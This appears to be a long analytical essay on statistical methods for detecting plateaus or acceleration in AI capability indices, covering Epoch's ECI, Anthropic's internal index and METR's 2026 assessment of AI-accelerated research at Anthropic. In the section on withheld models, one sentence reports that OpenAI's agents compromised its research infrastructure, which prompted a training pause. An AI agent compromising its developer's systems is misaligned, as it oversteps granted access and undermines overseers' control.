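An analyst who looks at only two or three months of releases can find either a stall or a boom. The table shows three short windows from the reasoning era, when the frontier rose by about 14 points a year over the whole era. The scores of record-setting models scatter around Epoch's line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the last column shows how much uncertainty that scatter alone adds to each annual rate.

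| Window | Gain (points) | Days | Points a year | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1, September–December 2024 | 6.0 | 96 | 23 | ±11 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, August–October 2025 | 0.3 | 61 | 2 | ±17 |
| GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro, October–December 2025 | 4.8 | 65 | 27 | ±16 |

All three rates are compatible with a steady 14 points a year. The fastest comes straight after the slowest, and both are calculated from GPT-5 Pro's score. That score was about two points below the line, which lowered the rate up to October and raised the rate after it.

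### A test for a plateau

A more reliable test takes six steps.

1. Fix the trend in advance. The analyst chooses the series, the start date and the curve, fits it to the models released up to a cutoff, and leaves it alone afterwards. Refitting after each disappointing model would bend the line towards the new scores and hide the shortfall.

2. Compute a prediction interval for the next models. For a straight line through n models, the interval at date x is the forecast plus or minus t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²). Here s is the scatter of the models around the line and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root allows for the new model's own scatter. The last term widens the interval as the forecast moves away from the data.

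3. Look for repeated misses on the same side. About one model in 20 falls below a 90% interval by chance. If the errors are independent, two in a row do so only once in 400 times.

4. Correct for a start date picked after seeing the data. Anyone who searches a series for its flattest stretch will find one. The right comparison is with the flattest stretch in many simulated series that have a constant slope and the same scatter.

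5. Rule out other causes, namely a test ceiling, a gap in releases and withheld models.

6. Check a second metric, preferably one built from different tests.

Scores below the trend line show only that progress was behind the trend for a period. If later models run parallel to the old line but at a lower level, growth has continued at the same rate after a setback. Progress has plateaued only if the slope through the later models is also near zero.

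The 2023 results are harder to interpret because Epoch's table omits a contender, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The table does include the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro, which came out the same winter. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 scored about seven and eight points below GPT-4.

Companies can also withhold or delay models. In summer 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) puts the pause at two weeks. Such a delay lengthens the wait for the next record but is weak evidence of how fast capability could grow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the trend in Anthropic's public models alone could be mistaken for steady growth with one jump, whereas its internal models show an acceleration.

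### GPT-5 and the trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment. That month *The New Yorker* published *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that the first reasoning models had made forecasts of early artificial general intelligence popular at the start of the year, but that by the second half people expected it even later than they had before those models. 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, adds that the mood reversed again in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion.

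GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line, which was at 150.1. GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4, and Epoch found dramatic gains for both models on the benchmarks that mattered in their time. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 21 points above GPT-4 in April, so people who had followed the releases in between saw a step of only three points.

Epoch's line is a lenient check, because Epoch drew it a year later and included GPT-5 in the fit. A stricter check fits a line only to the five reasoning models that set records before GPT-5, from o1-mini to o3-pro. That line rises by 14.4 points a year. The table compares its forecasts with the records that followed.

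| Record-setter | Release | Forecast | 90% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.5 | 146.5–154.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.9 | 148.4–157.5 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.6 | 149.6–159.6 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.5 | 150.3–160.7 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.7 | 151.8–163.5 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.8 | 152.6–165.0 | 158.6 |
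| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.7 | 154.0–167.5 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.6 | 155.3–169.9 | 162.5 |

Every record falls inside its interval, and the last is almost exactly on a line fixed a year earlier. The calculation uses the September 2026 scores, which differ slightly from those available in 2025, so it isn't quite a true forecast.

Seven of the eight scores are below the forecast. If each were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. But all eight forecasts come from one line, and if that line is slightly too high, most later models will fall below it. A run of small misses is therefore much weaker evidence than a run of scores outside the interval.

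The case for a slowdown was strongest in mid-November 2025. The best score had risen by 0.3 points since GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, barely above the lower end of its interval (149.4). Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat the previous record by nearly three points.

The choice of dates also makes the autumn look more unusual than it was. If the trend were a steady 14 points a year with the observed scatter, a gain as small as GPT-5 Pro's over 61 days would have a probability of about 11%. But there have been 12 intervals between records since September 2024. If all 12 were alike and independent, the probability of at least one gain that small would be about 75%.

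### How long a slowdown takes to show

A simple formula gives the approximate time needed to tell two slopes apart. Suppose the old slope is known, m models a year come out at even intervals after the possible change, and their scores scatter around the new line with standard deviation σ. After T years there are mT models, and their squared distances from the average date sum to about mT · T²/12. The new slope then has a squared standard error of 12σ² / (mT³). Requiring the slope difference d to equal two standard errors gives

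T³ = 48σ² / (m · d²)

The frontier series has had about seven record-setters a year since September 2024, so the table uses m = 7. It uses σ = 1.5 points, a little more than the scatter of the record-setters, because a fair test has to include models that set no record.

| Change in slope (points a year) | T (months) | T for an 80% chance of detection | T with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
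| 14 to 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 14 to 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 14 to 10.5 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

When the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the estimate exceeds that threshold only half the time, so the times in the second column are safer to use. The last column assumes that each model's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, which can happen when successive models share a base model or are weak on the same benchmarks. Over a long series, this correlation triples the variance of the slope and lengthens T by 44%.

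The shortest times are optimistic, because five months at this pace yields only three models, far too few to estimate both the slope and the scatter. Because of the cube in the formula, doubling the number of models shortens the wait by only about a fifth, while halving the scatter shortens it by more than a third.

A change would have been much harder to detect in 2023. If about three serious contenders came out each year, with errors of 2.5 points, a drop from 8 points a year to zero would have taken about 14 months to show, and Claude 3 Opus came out before then.

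### Waiting for a record

The formula assumes that analysts keep scoring new models, including those that don't set a record. A series that includes only record-setting models gains no points during a plateau, so its slope stays the same. The evidence for a plateau is then the time since the last record.

The 12 waits between records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 averaged 53 days. If records arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of waiting longer than w days is e^(−w/53), which is 5% for 159 days. When Epoch downloaded its data on 1 September 2026, 84 days had passed since Claude Fable 5, and the chance of waiting at least that long is about 20%. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored several points higher than Claude Fable 5.

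At the recent rate, a 352-day wait like GPT-4's would have a probability of about one in 800. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. But the recent rate is the wrong comparison for 2023, when fewer companies were competing. In Epoch's data with the older models, GPT-3.5 had led for 364 days before GPT-4 beat it by seven points. A second wait of about a year was not by itself a sign that progress had stopped.

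### Whether lost ground is regained

Even if growth resumes after a slow period, forecasts depend on whether the next models catch up with the old line. Two simple models give different answers:

Fixed trend: y(t) = a + b · t + e(t)

Random walk with drift: y(t + 1) = y(t) + b + e(t + 1)

With a fixed trend, each error affects only one score. If a model scores three points below the line, the next model should still be back on the line on average. In a random walk, growth continues from the last score, so the three-point shortfall carries over to every later score. At 14 points a year, that would delay every later milestone by about two and a half months.

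*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) models falling costs and improving performance in 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond repeatedly made forecasts from earlier data and compared them with what followed, and the model described the size of the errors well. In the model's simplest form, the variance of the forecast error τ steps ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/n, where n is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated drift. A fixed trend has no term for accumulating shocks, so its intervals can be far too narrow for long forecasts.

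The ECI records since 2024 look more like a fixed trend than a random walk. GPT-5 Pro was about two points below Epoch's line in October 2025. A random walk from its score predicts 152.8 for 11 December, while the line predicts 155.0. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1. Across all 13 reasoning records, after subtracting the trend, the correlation between one change and the next is about −0.6. The expected correlation is −0.5 for a fixed trend with independent errors and 0 for a simple random walk.

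Measurement error could produce much of that pattern. If a model's score is too low by chance, the next gain will look large even if true capability follows a random walk. And with 12 changes, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.3.

The slow year after GPT-4 fits the random walk better. The line through the five records up to GPT-4, extended forward, was 15 points above Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, 12.5 above o1-mini in September 2024 and 12.3 above Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The frontier was again growing at about the line's rate, but it had made up little of the shortfall, which at 12 points equals about ten months of growth. The early line is so uncertain that this pattern may be a coincidence, but it shows that growth can fully resume while capabilities stay permanently behind the forecast.

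### The disputed pause in global warming

Climate scientists argued for years about a similar slow period. An exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 the hottest year on record at the time. Surface temperatures rose slowly over the following years, and many commentators concluded that global warming had paused.

Starting the temperature series in 1998 flattens the slope because the first point is unusually high, as it is when an AI series starts at GPT-4. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the period beforehand, so it exaggerates the evidence for a slowdown when people chose the start year after seeing the data. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, corrected for this and found that the temperatures were consistent with steady warming since the 1970s plus random short-term variation. They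 also found that, by the same standard, the record heat of 2014 to 2016 didn't demonstrate an acceleration.

Fyfe and colleagues (2016) argued in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the slowdown was real. They compared the early 2000s with the faster warming of the preceding decades and with climate models, and pointed to physical causes such as natural variation in the Pacific. They didn't claim that long-term warming from greenhouse gases had stopped.

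The two papers partly answer different questions. Temperatures can rise more slowly for a decade, for identifiable reasons, without any change in the underlying rate. In the terms used for AI, Fyfe and colleagues described a period behind trend, while Rahmstorf and colleagues tested for a change of slope and found none. Unlike AI analysts, the climate researchers had regular measurements over many decades and a physical theory of what drives the trend.

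### A flat series inside OpenAI

A more recent claim of flat progress concerns coding agents used inside OpenAI. The company's September 2026 report covers tasks that its researchers gave the agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates from these results that the 80% time horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the whole period, and that July was close to the average. OpenAI stated that success rates had generally risen in several of the groups.

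This series had no earlier trend, so a test has to use one from elsewhere. At METR's January doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown 2.6-fold between January and July, and would have risen from 15 minutes in the middle of the period to about 24 in July. If β is 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the rise from 15 to 24 minutes increases the success rate on a 15-minute task only from 80% to 84%, which would be easy to miss in a single month. If monthly horizons scatter by half a doubling, the detection formula implies that it takes about six months of data to tell a complete stop from METR's pace, and six months was all Naam had.

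Naam did not pick a convenient start date, since OpenAI's published data began in January. But the 80% horizon may have been close to a ceiling. Agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes, and some of the failures may have come from unclear requests or faulty tools. Better models can't remove such failures, which would limit how far the 80% horizon could rise.

The mix of tasks also changed. Researchers increasingly gave the agents longer and higher-level work, which could hide an improvement if the newer tasks were harder than others of the same length. The bias could also go the other way. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises a warning from OpenAI's next report that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so better models don't necessarily explain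 the whole rise in success rates.

That report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the data to October. The first two rows of the table below give its success rates. The other rows come from fitting METR's success curve to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
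| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope parameter β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. This difference can reconcile the two readings of the September data. Success on long tasks rose quickly, but the curve became flatter, so the horizon at a high success rate hardly grew. Extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes is risky, though the result is close to Naam's own estimates.

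In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Naam no longer described the series as flat. He claimed that the horizon had grown from June to October, but much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He also estimated that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. A gap that large is strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do in real research, but not that progress has plateaued, because a constant gap of any size leaves the doubling time unchanged.

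A second metric, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, has also kept rising. It has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian article, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculated its figure itself. Because the ECI depends on benchmarks, it also can't show whether reliability on everyday research tasks is improving at the same pace. The most useful evidence of that would be further monthly results on a fixed mix of tasks, with unclear requests and tool failures counted separately.

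## Anthropic's acceleration estimate in 2026: from 1.4 to 4.3 times

Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its own version of the ECI. During 2026, Anthropic and METR used it to estimate how much faster Claude models were improving. The published estimates range from 1.5 to 4.3 times the earlier rate. A single jump in April 2026, followed by growth at the old rate, would account for a figure of about 1.4.

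The figure has practical consequences because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven research that compresses two years of progress into one, a ratio of 2.

### Two lines through the Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses Epoch AI's method but combines Epoch's public scores with results from Anthropic's own benchmarks. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both internal and external benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

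Other companies' models help to set the scale, but the trend line uses only Claude models. Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model that outscored all earlier ones and fitted two lines, as Epoch did for the whole field. It tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best one, and calculated the slope ratio for each. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the card, lists the slopes for two of the three breakpoints.

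| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio | Models on the later line | Days covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2 | 61 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the later slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on only two scores, those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A straight line can always pass exactly through two points, so there are no residuals to judge the fit by.

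Errors in the scores also matter more over a shorter period. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as Claude Fable 5's on the public index, the 95% margin on the later slope is ±15 points a year with three models and ±33 with two. If the earlier slope is treated as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.2 to 6.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 and from 0.9 to 2.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, so the lower of the two published ratios is compatible with no acceleration.

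The ratio also depends on the dates used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. A gain of 8 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, well below the card's 67.4. A gap of 43 days would give the card's figure, so Anthropic, whose staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, may have dated the model before its announcement. The scores, which were read by eye, could also be slightly wrong. But with only two models, moving one date by 18 days changes the ratio from 3.1 to 4.3.

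The same analysis converted the 8-point jump into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for the newer model. That is well above the 55-hour upper end of METR's later interval for an early version of the newer model. Epoch's rough rate of 5 points per doubling would have given 36 hours, which is within the interval, although a point on Anthropic's scale may not equal a point on Epoch's.

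### How Anthropic checked the ratio

Anthropic repeated the fit without certain families of benchmarks and without certain groups of models. It also ran what it calls a walk-forward analysis, which re-estimates every score at each past release date using only the data available then. A new model can look like a break in the trend at release and then move back towards the trend line as more results arrive. The analysis tests whether earlier Claude models had also looked like breaks at release.

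The card gives no figures for these checks. Its description of the method refers to the "relative stability" of the ratio, but its conclusion states that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". Both can be true if every variant shows a bend but its size differs between variants.

The error bars on Anthropic's chart are probably too narrow. They come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so the refits resemble one another more than results from new benchmarks would. For a simple average of independent results, leaving out a random fifth each time produces a spread half as large as the true standard error (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). AECI scores come from a more complicated calculation, but the same problem applies.

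The error bars for Mythos Preview are wide. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, so few results help determine its score. The company considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable set could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. It used benchmarks it already tracked internally, which kept it from choosing them to fit the result, but they reflect what the company already considered worth measuring.

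### Claude Opus 4.7 returns to the old line

Anthropic did not know in April whether later models would continue the steeper trend. The next evidence came from the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, in which Anthropic fitted a single line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, or four weeks ahead of the trend, and within the error bars. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead.

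Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not count as a frontier model. The table below shows estimates of how the ratio would have changed if Opus 4.7 had counted. The calculation assumes that the earlier line's slope stays at 13.6 points a year, that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fall exactly on that line, and that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were released on the same day.

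| Breakpoint | Published ratio | Estimate without Opus 4.7 | Estimate with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The simplified calculation gives a ratio close to the published one for the earlier break but a lower one for the later break, partly because it uses the 61 days between announcements. With either break, including one ordinary model reduces the apparent acceleration by at least a third.

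An analyst who wants to know what Anthropic can build has reason to follow its best model and leave out Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 is the fairer comparison with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 if Mythos Preview belongs to a larger and more expensive class of model. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes this second argument, suggesting that the first model of a new size produces a one-time gain and that Opus 4.7 shows no faster progress within the old size. The comment adds that if Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on the outputs of Mythos Preview, the Opus line may have stayed on trend only because of the larger model.

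### METR's assessment of November 2026

Anthropic's later estimates were lower than 4.3. According to Zvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, though that figure may not be a slope ratio. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of about 1.7.

METR then made its own estimate, for which its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the report on 5 November, the same day as its separate review of the research-automation section in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items as too sensitive.

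METR put the breakpoint at October 2025. AECI scores then grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as intervals for ratios often do. If the later slope is 28 points a year and the earlier one is 15, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier slope is a fifth lower, the ratio rises to 2.3, but if it is a fifth higher, the ratio falls only to 1.6.

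Most of the METR staff on the project believe that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes METR's remark that the team still disagreed about the evidence. The team had expected diminishing returns and dependence on computing power to make a marked acceleration unlikely.

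The estimate also depends on METR's method. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that it varies more across the report's methods than the 1.5 to 2.8 interval suggests.

Outsiders cannot repeat most of the analysis. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions relied on redacted material, though METR was free to publish them and to disclose that reliance. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

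ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Three models that Anthropic had not released

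METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku 5.5 card's 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

The three models can change the estimate a lot because they fall in the last four months of the series. These internal models are also why Zvi believes the series shows more than a single jump.

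Leaving out unreleased models makes a company's progress look slower if it has begun to hold models back for longer. But including them steepens the later trend line if an analyst dates released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, because the newest points then appear earlier. Anthropic staff, for example, began using Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement.

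Suppose the earlier slope is 15 points a year and the newest model has gained 28.5 points in the 12 months since the break, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the newest model were instead dated by its release six weeks later, the same gain would have taken 13.4 months and the ratio would be 1.7. Inconsistent dating could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between the Haiku 5.5 card and METR's report. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid the problem.

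METR's data also include an unreleased model from 2022. If METR used it in the fit, it would strongly affect the earlier slope because its date is so far from the others. A high score would flatten the earlier line and raise the ratio, and a low score would do the opposite.

### Other laboratories' models

Anthropic's index compares the company with its own past, so catching up with other companies would also raise the index's slope. OpenAI and Google set every ECI record from August 2025 until Claude Fable 5 set one in June 2026, so some of the acceleration may come from Anthropic catching up.

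The choice of comparison caused some confusion about Mythos Preview. Todd (2026) reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model on the ECI trend, while on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader of Todd's newsletter replied that both claims came from the same AECI scores. Both can be true, because a model can be far above its own company's trend and still be on the whole field's trend.

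A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores gives a smaller acceleration for the field as a whole. The best score from any company rose by 14.8 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. The table gives the ratio of the two rates, along with three variants.

| End of the later period | Ratio, break at GPT-5 Pro's score | Ratio, break on Epoch's trend line |
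|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Moving the break up from GPT-5 Pro's low score to the line removes any sign of acceleration before June. The ratios in the second row are probably too high, because Fable 5.2's score comes from a later edition of the index.

Now that Anthropic has led the field, it should become clearer whether its progress accelerated or it was catching up with competitors. A company with the best models has nobody to catch up with, so Anthropic's progress after June 2026 is better evidence of acceleration than its gains over the previous winter. METR's three unreleased models all finished training after June 2026.

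### A jump or a steeper slope

The size of Mythos Preview and the return of Opus 4.7 to the old line give some support to the one-jump explanation. If it is right, the slope ratio should fall over time, because the same jump is spread over a longer period. The ratio should instead stay near 2 if the growth rate has doubled.

The calculation below uses Anthropic's old slope of 13.6 points a year and the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend line. If there is a single jump, the ratio of the new slope to the old one over T years is 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 · T).

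| Time since the break | Single jump, then the old slope | Slope doubled at the break |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.0 |

After six months, the two explanations are almost indistinguishable, so the ratio of 1.86 in the Mythos Preview card was little evidence of which was right. By October 2026, a year after METR's breakpoint, the difference was large enough to help tell them apart.

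METR's 1.9 favours a lasting acceleration, but its interval does not rule out the other explanation. The table compares only the start and end of each period. A fitted line can be steeper than that comparison suggests, because a jump in the middle of the period tilts it upwards. If models appear at even intervals and the jump comes halfway through the year, connected lines give a ratio of about 1.5 and separate lines give about 1.6. Both are just within METR's interval, which starts at 1.5.

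The April jump alone does not account for METR's central estimate. A ratio of 1.9 means a gain of about 26 points in a year, or 1.9 times Anthropic's old slope. Ordinary growth and the jump together provide 19.4, which leaves more than six points, about the size of a second jump, to come from the models after Mythos Preview. The index data cannot distinguish two separate breakthroughs from a steadily faster rate. Both give similar short forecasts, but the forecasts differ over several years because a steady rate continues, while breakthroughs may not.

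METR had better data for this question than Anthropic had in April. The detection formula from the previous section gives about six months for a doubled slope to become detectable, if four record-setting models come out each year with the same scatter as before. Mythos Preview came out sooner than that, four and a half months after Opus 4.5.

### A slow baseline and tasks that are easy to check

The ratio also rises if growth in the earlier period was unusually slow. METR lists unusually slow growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

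METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it leaves out the jump from Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, to Claude 3 Opus. That jump was about eight points on the public ECI, as large as the one to Mythos Preview. If a point has roughly the same value on both scales, starting from Claude 2.1 would raise an earlier slope from 15 to about 16.6 points a year and lower an acceleration ratio from 1.9 to 1.7. Including the Mythos Preview jump in the new trend while leaving a similar one out of the old trend needs a justification.

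Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the field's previous acceleration to April 2024. Nearly all of METR's comparison period falls after that date, so in this respect the baseline is already fast. If METR is right, Anthropic's doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work. Suppose the rate of progress doubled on checkable tasks and did not change on others. An index that gave checkable tasks 80% of the weight would show a ratio of 1.8, while one that weighted both kinds equally would show 1.5.

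METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a single line fitted since October 2025 would partly average out that rise. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact. And if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could be faster over the next year than over the last.

### The slope and its cause

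A slope ratio cannot show why progress sped up. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. By November, METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the current acceleration, about 80% according to Infobae, though with great uncertainty. The two views are partly compatible, because METR also believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

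Staff surveys are a poor way to estimate how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's progress. In April, the company's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would require an uplift roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that calculation, since the AI Futures Project's model implies that speeding up human labour about eightfold would be enough. In October, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

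### How forecasters responded

According to Zvi, many forecasters expected powerful AI sooner after reading METR's report. He changed his own forecast only slightly because he already expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both figures are below METR's interval, but 1.3 is at the low end of the wider range METR gave as its judgement.

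Ajeya Cotra, commenting on a report by her colleagues at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The measured ratio cannot confirm this, because METR's interval includes values above and below 2, and Anthropic's discussion in April concerned acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have produced a ratio of about 1.7.

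Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads, which are a separate measure from AECI. His forecast, which Zvi quotes, is that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. A doubled AECI slope does not by itself imply either date.

METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy.
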